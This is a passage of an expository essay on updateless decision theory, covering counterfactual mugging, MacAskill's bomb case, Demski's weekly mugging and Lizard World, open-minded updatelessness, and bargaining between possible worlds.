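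Dai raised a different worry about updating to DiGiovanni. Agents that can rewrite themselves have reason to stop updating and to give up their indexical values. If many agents did so, agents that don't update would make most of the decisions in the universe. Dai found it strange that almost nobody would be reasoning correctly if updating were correct. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them not to, and that no predecessor has bound him. If that is why they don't update, the fact that they are the majority gives him no reason to stop updating.

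### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill offers a simpler reason to update in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Under his principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, if you are certain which state the world is in and how much utility each action would give you, you should choose the action that gives you the most. After heads in the counterfactual mugging, you know that paying costs you $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it seems you should refuse under this principle.

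MacAskill illustrates it with two open boxes, one of which you must take. The left box contains a bomb that will set you on fire and kill you slowly if you take it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. In a note, she explains that she predicted you would take the right box. If she had predicted the left, she would not have put a bomb in it. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so you will never deal with another predictor.

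Taking the left box is still the better policy by the prior. People who would take it almost always find no bomb and pay nothing, while people who take the right box lose $100. Taking the right box is the better policy only if burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks recommending the left box is much worse than anything causal or evidential decision theory recommends, because you can see the bomb.

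One of his readers compared the objection to a gambler who loses a bet at overwhelmingly favourable odds and then complains that accepting it was irrational. Another compared it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed. These comparisons work for someone choosing a policy in advance, but not for someone standing in front of the boxes, because that person can still pay $100 and live, while the gambler has already lost and the passengers can't get off.

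A better reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't specify which worlds your utility covers. If it covers only your own world, you should refuse to pay in the mugging and take the right box in the bomb case. If you also care about other worlds, you can be certain which world you are in and still think that paying is best overall. So someone who accepts the care reading can accept the principle and still pay the predictor. To rule this out, MacAskill would have to add that rational agents care only about their own world, which is the point in dispute. Even so, taking the bomb requires really caring about saving $100 for a vast number of merely possible counterparts, which hardly anyone does.

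People do sometimes accept a small certain loss for the sake of what they might have been. Another of MacAskill's readers gave the example of refusing to answer questions about a crime. An innocent person usually does better by saying they are innocent, but if innocent people always answered, silence would reveal guilt. An innocent person who stays silent is harder to tell apart from the version of themselves who had something to hide.

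You might also be the predictor's simulation, with no real bomb in front of you, but that possibility gives you no reason to go left if your values are selfish and indexical. If you are the simulation, your choice doesn't matter to you, because you will stop existing as soon as you make it. If you are real, going left will kill you, so you go right. Before looking, you would have preferred to bind yourself to go left, but you didn't. One participant in a discussion of the case couldn't see how to answer someone who reasons this way, except by showing that such values are wrong.

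### Dai's later doubts

By 2023 Dai wasn't sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track. The list of problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* starts with indexical values and also includes a doubt close to the argument's first premise. The theory treats different ways of reasoning about your own place in the world as different preferences. Dai asks whether that is right, and where such preferences are supposed to come from.

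He also describes a case where a causal reasoner does better than the updateless agents around it. A referee randomly picks two players from a group of two updateless agents and one causal reasoner. The two play a prisoner's dilemma, and nobody knows which kind of partner they have. Say each player gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both inform. If only one informs, the informer gets 5 and the silent partner gets 0.

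Each updateless agent in the game has an even chance of playing against the other updateless agent. If both stay silent, each expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, which is better than the 1 they would get by informing. The causal reasoner informs and gets 5. If it became updateless, everyone would stay silent and it would get only 3, so it has no reason to change. This is a problem for anyone who defends updateless theories on the grounds that other agents would choose to adopt them. A reader replied that it is always an advantage if people wrongly expect you to act as they do. The case is also more about causal reasoning than updating, since nobody makes an observation that excludes a world.

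Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, was more confident. She argued that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so people who don't are failing to be rational. Indexical values, like hyperbolic discounting, may accurately describe human psychology, but she thinks a rational agent's conflicting selves should be able to negotiate a coherent set of values. This is plausible if they negotiate before the coin lands, but afterwards a selfish version of you who is being asked for $100 has nothing to gain by negotiating.

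Dai has since said he no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, though it still seems better to him than any other specific approach he knows. If he ends up following it, he expects it will be because he has come to think it is right, not because an earlier self committed him to it. He is even less willing to endorse building it into AI systems, which might never give it up if the theory is always right by its own standards.

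### Caring a little less

Dai suggests that people might care less about excluded worlds without becoming indifferent to them. Suppose that after heads, you give the tails worlds a fraction k of the weight you give the heads worlds. If paying costs c and the prize is z, paying is worth it when k × z > c, or k > c / z.

| Case | Cost | Prize | Pay if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's version | $100 | $10,000 | 0.01 |
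| The standard case here | $100 | $1,000 | 0.1 |
| A favourable bet | $1 | $2 | 0.5 |
| Dai's variant | $100 | $101 | about 0.99 |

In the favourable bet, from one of MacAskill's readers, a predictor stakes $2 against your $1 on a fair coin. If you win, it pays only if it predicts that you would have paid after losing. Someone who would pay for a prize of $10,000 but not for one of $101 could have a k anywhere from just above 0.01 to about 0.99, so those two answers barely narrow down how much they care.

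How much you care about the other world may also depend on what is at stake there. Dai considered a utility function with two parts, an updateless part for other people's interests and a self-regarding part that changes with each observation. Suppose 30% of the value you see in money is the good you could do for others with it. Your k is then 0.3 for money but zero for something that affects only your counterpart, such as a stubbed toe. After heads, you count your counterpart's $1,000 prize as $300, so you pay. You would count a $101 prize as about $30, so you would refuse.

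Partial concern makes the conflict with your earlier self smaller, but only a k of 1 removes it. Before the toss, you want to pay whenever the prize is more than $100, but after heads you will pay only if it is more than $100 / k. With a k of 0.5, you disagree with your earlier self about every prize between $100 and $200. If the prize is just under $200, binding yourself the evening before would be worth almost $50. With a k of 0.9, you disagree only about prizes between $100 and about $111, and binding yourself is never worth more than about $5.56.

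Suppose each further observation multiplies your concern for every excluded world by the same factor k. If k is 0.9, your concern for the tails worlds falls below 0.1 after 22 observations, and you refuse in the standard case. You gradually become an ordinary updater, at a rate that depends on whether a glance at a coin counts as one observation or several.

You could instead give every excluded world the same fraction, however long ago you excluded it. But then how much you care about one excluded world relative to another can change. Suppose k is 0.5 and a referee tosses two fair coins. The first lands heads. A world where both land tails now counts half as much to you as a world where only the second does, so you would rather someone got $100 in the latter than $150 in the former. Then the second coin lands heads too. Both worlds are now excluded and count equally, so you would rather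 someone got the $150.

An agent can avoid these reversals by choosing unequal weights before the toss and keeping them. For example, it can care half as much about tails worlds as about heads worlds, whatever it later sees. But this differs from caring less about worlds that turn out not to be its own, because the agent doesn't know before the toss which worlds those will be. An agent that favours its own world even slightly will sometimes disagree with its earlier self. On Hedden's view, that is no more irrational than disagreeing with someone else.

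## Can an agent learn if it never stops caring?

An agent that still cares fully about every world the evidence rules out never disagrees with its earlier self. But it gives each world the same weight on its last day as on its first, so it seems to have learned nothing.

A medical test shows why this doesn't follow. A doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of having an infection. The test comes back positive for 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy ones. Treatment is unpleasant, but leaving an infection untreated is far worse.

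| Worlds | Weight | Utility if treated | Utility if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive test | 0.09 | 80 | 0 |
| Infected, negative test | 0.01 | 80 | 0 |
| Healthy, positive test | 0.09 | 90 | 100 |
| Healthy, negative test | 0.81 | 90 | 100 |

Without a test, the doctor does nothing, because that scores 90 and treating scores 89. With the test, the best policy is to treat only after a positive result, which scores 0.09 × 80 + 0.09 × 90 + 0.81 × 100 = 96.3.

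After a positive result, an updateful doctor raises the chance of infection to 0.5, scores treatment at 85 and no treatment at 50, and treats. An updateless doctor still gives the infected worlds a total weight of 0.1, but she treats too, because the best policy includes treating after a positive result. The same holds for a long series of tests, since a policy can specify what to do after every possible series of results. Her policy already contains her response to evidence, so her prior can stay fixed.

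In the discussion of Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky described updateless learning as reacting to information the way your past self would have wanted. He added that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant. Continuing to care about a world that the evidence has excluded puts the agent at a disadvantage only when something links its conduct to that world.

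### One coin, every week

In 2024 Demski described a counterfactual mugging that never ends. The predictor tosses one fair coin, it lands heads, and you hand over $100. A week later the predictor comes back, explains that the same toss still counts, and asks for another $100. It will return every week forever. If the coin had landed tails, you would have received $1,000 in every week for which the predictor expected you to pay on heads. (Demski's prize is $10,000 a week.)

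By your prior, paying is worth the same $450 in the hundredth week as in the first. Demski assumes that every dollar is equally valuable and that later weeks count for slightly less, so that the total over endless weeks is finite. An updateless agent therefore pays forever. After 100 weeks it has given away $10,000 for the sake of a counterpart who would have received $100,000. Demski expects that by then many people who were happy to pay at first would feel like fools.

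If the predictor instead tossed a new coin each week, you would lose $100 in about half the weeks and gain $1,000 in the others, so in almost every world you would gain about $450 a week on average. You could learn from experience that paying is profitable. With a single toss, the expected gain from paying is still $450 a week under the prior, but someone in the heads worlds never sees any of the profit.

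One of Demski's readers thought this was no different from a single mugging with a recurring payment. That seems right. If it is reasonable to give up $10,000 so that a counterpart gets $100,000, it is hard to see why paying in instalments would change that. Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already share the worry, and considers the next example more convincing.

### Lizard World

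Suppose your prior gives some weight to Lizard World, where you wake up among lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they reward anyone whose policy is to act like an updater on Earth. In Demski's version, Lizard World has half the total weight, but the argument works with much less if the reward is large enough. Say the weight is 0.01 and the reward is $1 million. In expectation, a policy of refusing to pay in counterfactual muggings then gains 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 from the lizards and gives up only 0.99 × $450 = $445.50 on Earth.

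So an updateless agent with this prior refuses to pay the predictor. It sees that it is on Earth and knows it will never meet a lizard, but neither fact changes its calculation. An agent that updates stops caring about Lizard World once it observes that it is on Earth.

This casts doubt on the usual claim that updateless agents pay in the counterfactual mugging. The claim assumes that the agent's prior matches the story, with half the weight on each side of the coin and no weight on anything else that matters. A real agent would have to learn that it was in such a story, which would require a prior broad enough to include many strange possibilities. Some of those possibilities could then determine what it does.

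A reader objected that updaters have the same problem. An updater might start out confident that a god who never intervenes in the world will reward people after death for not eating apples, and then avoid apples all its life. Demski replied that an updater has more ways to escape. Evidence can lower the weight of a bad hypothesis, and a prior that favours simple hypotheses may give it little weight to begin with. But no evidence can count against a god who leaves no trace, so an updater that starts out confident in one is as stuck as an updateless agent. An updateless agent, however, can also be stuck caring about worlds that its evidence has ruled out.

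The same reader asked why a good prior wouldn't solve the problem by giving such possibilities very little weight. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* casts doubt on this, because an agent that never updates magnifies any error in its prior. Such an agent may be safe only if its prior already contains near-perfect knowledge of our universe.

A partial remedy is to start from a later prior, formed after the agent has learned the basic facts about its universe. The agent then no longer cares about the lizards, but it also loses its reason to pay in the blue-sky mugging, since a prior that includes the colour of the sky gives no weight to people under a green one.

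### The price of letting a fact matter

Soto thinks every agent faces a trade-off between learning and staying committed. If you let your actions depend on a fact, you can adapt them to the world you are in. If you don't, you and your counterparts can all carry out one plan, and other people can't influence you by controlling what you find out.

Soto accepted Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, but this doesn't remove the trade-off. In Soto's terms, the agent can learn whatever it likes, but it still has to choose which facts its later actions should depend on. It must use its prior to make that choice, and agents with different priors will choose differently.

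The trade-off also applies to mathematics. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, with even for heads and odd for tails. The predictor could let you choose the position before explaining the game, to show that it hasn't picked a digit that suits it. Until you work out the digit, you give each possibility a weight of 0.5 and want to be someone who pays. If you then calculate that the digit is even and update, you will refuse.

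If you knew exactly when the digit would be useful, you could have both benefits. For example, if it could only come up on a quiz show, you could commit to using it there and nowhere else. Soto answers that people rarely know in advance when they will need a piece of knowledge, or even what they might learn.

One participant in the discussion of Soto's post suggested, as a compromise, that an agent update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto responded that philosophers influenced by W. V. Quine deny that there is a sharp line between truths we can find by reasoning alone and truths that depend on observation, and that other agents might gain an advantage by refusing to update on calculations. The first difficulty seems less serious in practice because, as the participant replied, an agent can update on whatever it computes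 internally.

The care reading partly supports this compromise. If the trillionth digit of pi is even, there is no possible world where it is odd, so nobody in such a world can gain or lose. The 0.5 weight on "odd" reflects ignorance and is hard to reinterpret as concern for anyone. A reader who would keep paying in the weekly coin mugging leaned towards never paying in the pi version, partly because a universe with a different digit would be inconsistent. But before you calculate the digit, you can't tell which case is impossible, and you would still like to bind yourself to pay.

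Dai's updateless theory goes further and keeps the agent's original opinions about mathematics as well as its weights on observations. *Existing UDTs* objects that the agent could then follow a stupid policy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Suppose you start out 99% confident that the digit is odd, when it is actually even, and the predictor offers a prize of only $2 a week. By your prior, paying is worth 0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $100 = $0.98, so you hand over $100 every week for a $2 prize that nobody could ever have won, even if you have had a proof all along that the digit is even.

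### Possibilities nobody had thought of

A policy chosen in advance can cover only the possibilities that the agent has thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed a way to handle the rest. They worried that an early AI system might commit to a plan before it had thought of something important.

Their example is based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Alice's opponent can predict her perfectly and moves first, and she sees his move before choosing hers. She gets 0 if he swerves and she drives on, −1 if he drives on and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to swerve whenever he drives on, he will drive on and she will get −1. She therefore commits to driving on whatever he does, so that he swerves and she gets 0.

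Then he drives on anyway. Alice had thought this was impossible, and she now considers for the first time that he might be a crazy driver who never swerves, whatever he predicts. An *open-mindedly updateless* agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of this possibility. It then follows the best policy still open to it under that revised prior.

Let c be the weight that Alice decides she should have given to crazy drivers. Always driving on scores −10c, since she crashes only if the other driver is crazy. Swerving whenever the other driver drives on scores −1, because an ordinary driver will predict it and drive on, just as a crazy one would. If c is 0.5, driving on scores −5, so she swerves. If c is 0.05, driving on scores only −0.5, so she keeps going and crashes.

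An updater in Alice's position would swerve whatever the value of c, because she can see the other car coming at her. Alice revises her prior because she has thought of a new kind of driver, but she still doesn't condition on seeing the other driver keep going. The LessWrong reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, similarly describes the aim as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on evidence.

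An ordinary driver can exploit this if he knows that Alice will give crazy drivers a weight of 0.5 as soon as she thinks of them. He can drive on deliberately to put the idea in her head, and she will swerve. Macé and colleagues also describe a guarded version of the theory, in which the agent doesn't revise its policy when doing so would let someone exploit it. But a guarded Alice would crash into drivers who really are crazy. Macé and colleagues prefer the unguarded version, though others can sometimes exploit it, because the agent then follows the policy that is best according to its improved prior.

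An agent that changes its prior is no longer perfectly consistent over time, though the inconsistency may be small. Discarding a model when it fails a statistical test violates the rule of conditioning, but Weinstein (2012) proved in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* that people who do this only rarely are approximately consistent, and that a bookmaker can force only small losses on them.

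Open-minded updatelessness also needs a way to choose the new prior. One popular rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratios between the old weights. The stallholder gave rain, cloud and sun weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If she then thinks of snow and gives it 0.1, the others shrink to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. Critics object that a new idea can also change the old ratios. Thinking of snow might remind her that it is winter, which could make sun less likely relative to cloud. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) finds no settled alternative. The standard arguments all support the same rules for responding to evidence, but they support several different rules for responding to new possibilities.

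An agent may also know that it has missed something without knowing what. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) first models an agent that adopts a new set of hypotheses after each surprise and is certain that the truth is among them, however often it has been wrong before. It then adds a second agent, which suspects that its current set is also incomplete. This second agent has good reason to hesitate before committing for life to a policy based on its current prior.

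Soto argues that open-minded updatelessness leaves the basic trade-off in place, because someone still has to decide which discoveries justify revising the prior and which are merely evidence. An agent that counts almost every discovery as a new possibility is close to being an updater, while one that counts hardly any stays committed to its first ideas. The agent must choose between these policies using what it knows now, and it may choose badly. One reader replied that if the agent knows of a particular danger in staying open-minded, closing its mind can be the right choice under the theory itself, and if it knows of none, it has no reason to stop being open-minded.

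### Letting concern run out

Thinking of new possibilities doesn't help with the weekly mugging, since you knew about the tails worlds from the start. Demski therefore considers a stronger requirement called *eventual learning*, under which an agent keeps using an old prior for a while but eventually acts as if it had updated on each fact. You would pay the predictor for a while and then stop, which again puts you in conflict with your earlier self, who wanted you to keep paying. Demski doesn't fully endorse the requirement and offers it mainly to show what updateless theories lack.

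Demski also suggests treating the choice as a bargain between possible worlds. Suppose the predictor will come five times and you have $500. Imagine one advocate for the heads worlds and another for the tails worlds. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. A standard solution from the mathematician John Nash picks the deal that maximizes the product of their gains.

| Times you pay | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
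|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $1,500 | 600,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $2,500 | 750,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $3,500 | 700,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $4,500 | 450,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $5,500 | 0 |

The best deal is to pay twice and then stop. This fits the feeling that you owe the tails worlds something but not everything you have. But Demski admits that the tails advocate has nothing to offer in return, so the heads advocate would agree only as part of some larger bargain.

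### Can a weight be wrong?

Demski developed the bargaining idea in *Geometric UDT* (2025) with the example of a powerful machine that people built to give them what they value. They value either rainbows or puppies, with a weight of 0.5 on each, and the machine will soon find out which. Making rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, making puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and anything else is worth nothing.

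The result depends on whether people's values extend to other worlds. If they don't, people who value puppies want them only in their own world. If they do, these people also want the machine to make puppies in the world where people value rainbows, and the rainbow-lovers want it to make rainbows in the puppy-lovers' world. Demski calls values that extend to other worlds "nosy neighbors".

| Policy | Values cover one world | Values cover both worlds |
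|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people there value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people there don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, the updateless machine makes whatever people turn out to value, just as the doctor treats patients who test positive. In the second, it makes rainbows even after discovering that people value puppies.

One reader thought this was the right answer. If neither set of values depends on which world is actual, the machine has no reason to find out, so it should make whatever scores more. Demski replied that it depends on what the two weights of 0.5 represent. If people care about rainbows and puppies in those proportions, the machine should make rainbows. But if the weights represent uncertainty about what people value, making rainbows for people who love puppies is a disaster the machine could have avoided.

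Demski again proposes a Nash bargain, with the updateful policy as the fallback if bargaining fails. In the second case, no policy is better for both sides than making what people in each world value, so the machine does that. This is equivalent to replacing the "honest" weights of 0.5 with "fair" weights of about 0.47 on rainbows and 0.53 on puppies, under which no policy beats the fallback. But two exactly opposed hypotheses can block every improvement, since whatever helps one harms the other.

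In the same discussion, Demski remarked that in updateless theories probabilities feel more like a "caring measure". This makes it harder to say what is wrong with Lizard World. If the weight of 0.01 on the lizards is a belief, it is a poor one for someone on Earth to act on, and evidence should correct it. But if it measures care, seeing Earth doesn't show that the weight was wrong, just as finding yourself in Leeds doesn't show that people in Lima don't matter. The agent may then be right to refuse the predictor for the lizards' sake.

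The care reading also answers an objection to another of Demski's ideas, choosing a prior that limits how much one world can demand of another. Such a prior looks like wishful thinking if it is a belief, because reality could contain lizards anyway. But if the prior measures care, the agent can believe that such worlds are possible and still decline to organise its life around them, as someone might refuse a friend who never stops asking for favours.

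However, many of the weights in these examples come from opinions about the world. People give heads and tails equal weight because they think the coin is fair, and they would have used different weights if they had thought it was bent. A weight chosen for that reason can be mistaken just as an ordinary belief can, like 99% confidence in the wrong digit of pi. Demski says that calling the coin "fair" already assumes some standard for a correct prior, and that having a reason according to your prior isn't the same as having a good reason.

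Even if the weights are values, people can change them for good reasons. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that under fairly general conditions, an agent should expect to gain by thinking more carefully about its values before acting. In their example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Suppose the arborist rates sharing the orange at 10, then sees on reflection that there are two equally likely ways to share it, worth 14 and 6. The average is still 10, but the arborist can now ask for the one worth 14.

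This kind of reflection makes the agent's existing commitments more precise. It could show the agent which events in Lizard World matter to it, but it gives no reason to care less about the lizards just because none are around. Open-minded updatelessness fits the care reading better in this respect. Someone who has never considered whether insects suffer may start to care about them when the question comes up, and this needn't change how she weighs dogs' interests against cats'. Reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the old ratios, is therefore easier to defend for care than for belief.

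An agent might still decide on reflection that she never cared about the lizards that much and wrote down the wrong prior. This would be a real correction, but it is hard to tell apart from updating. After forty years on Earth, she may find it obvious that Lizard World deserved almost no weight, and her counterpart on Lizard World may think the same about Earth. If each revises her "original" prior to match, both have updated on where they live.
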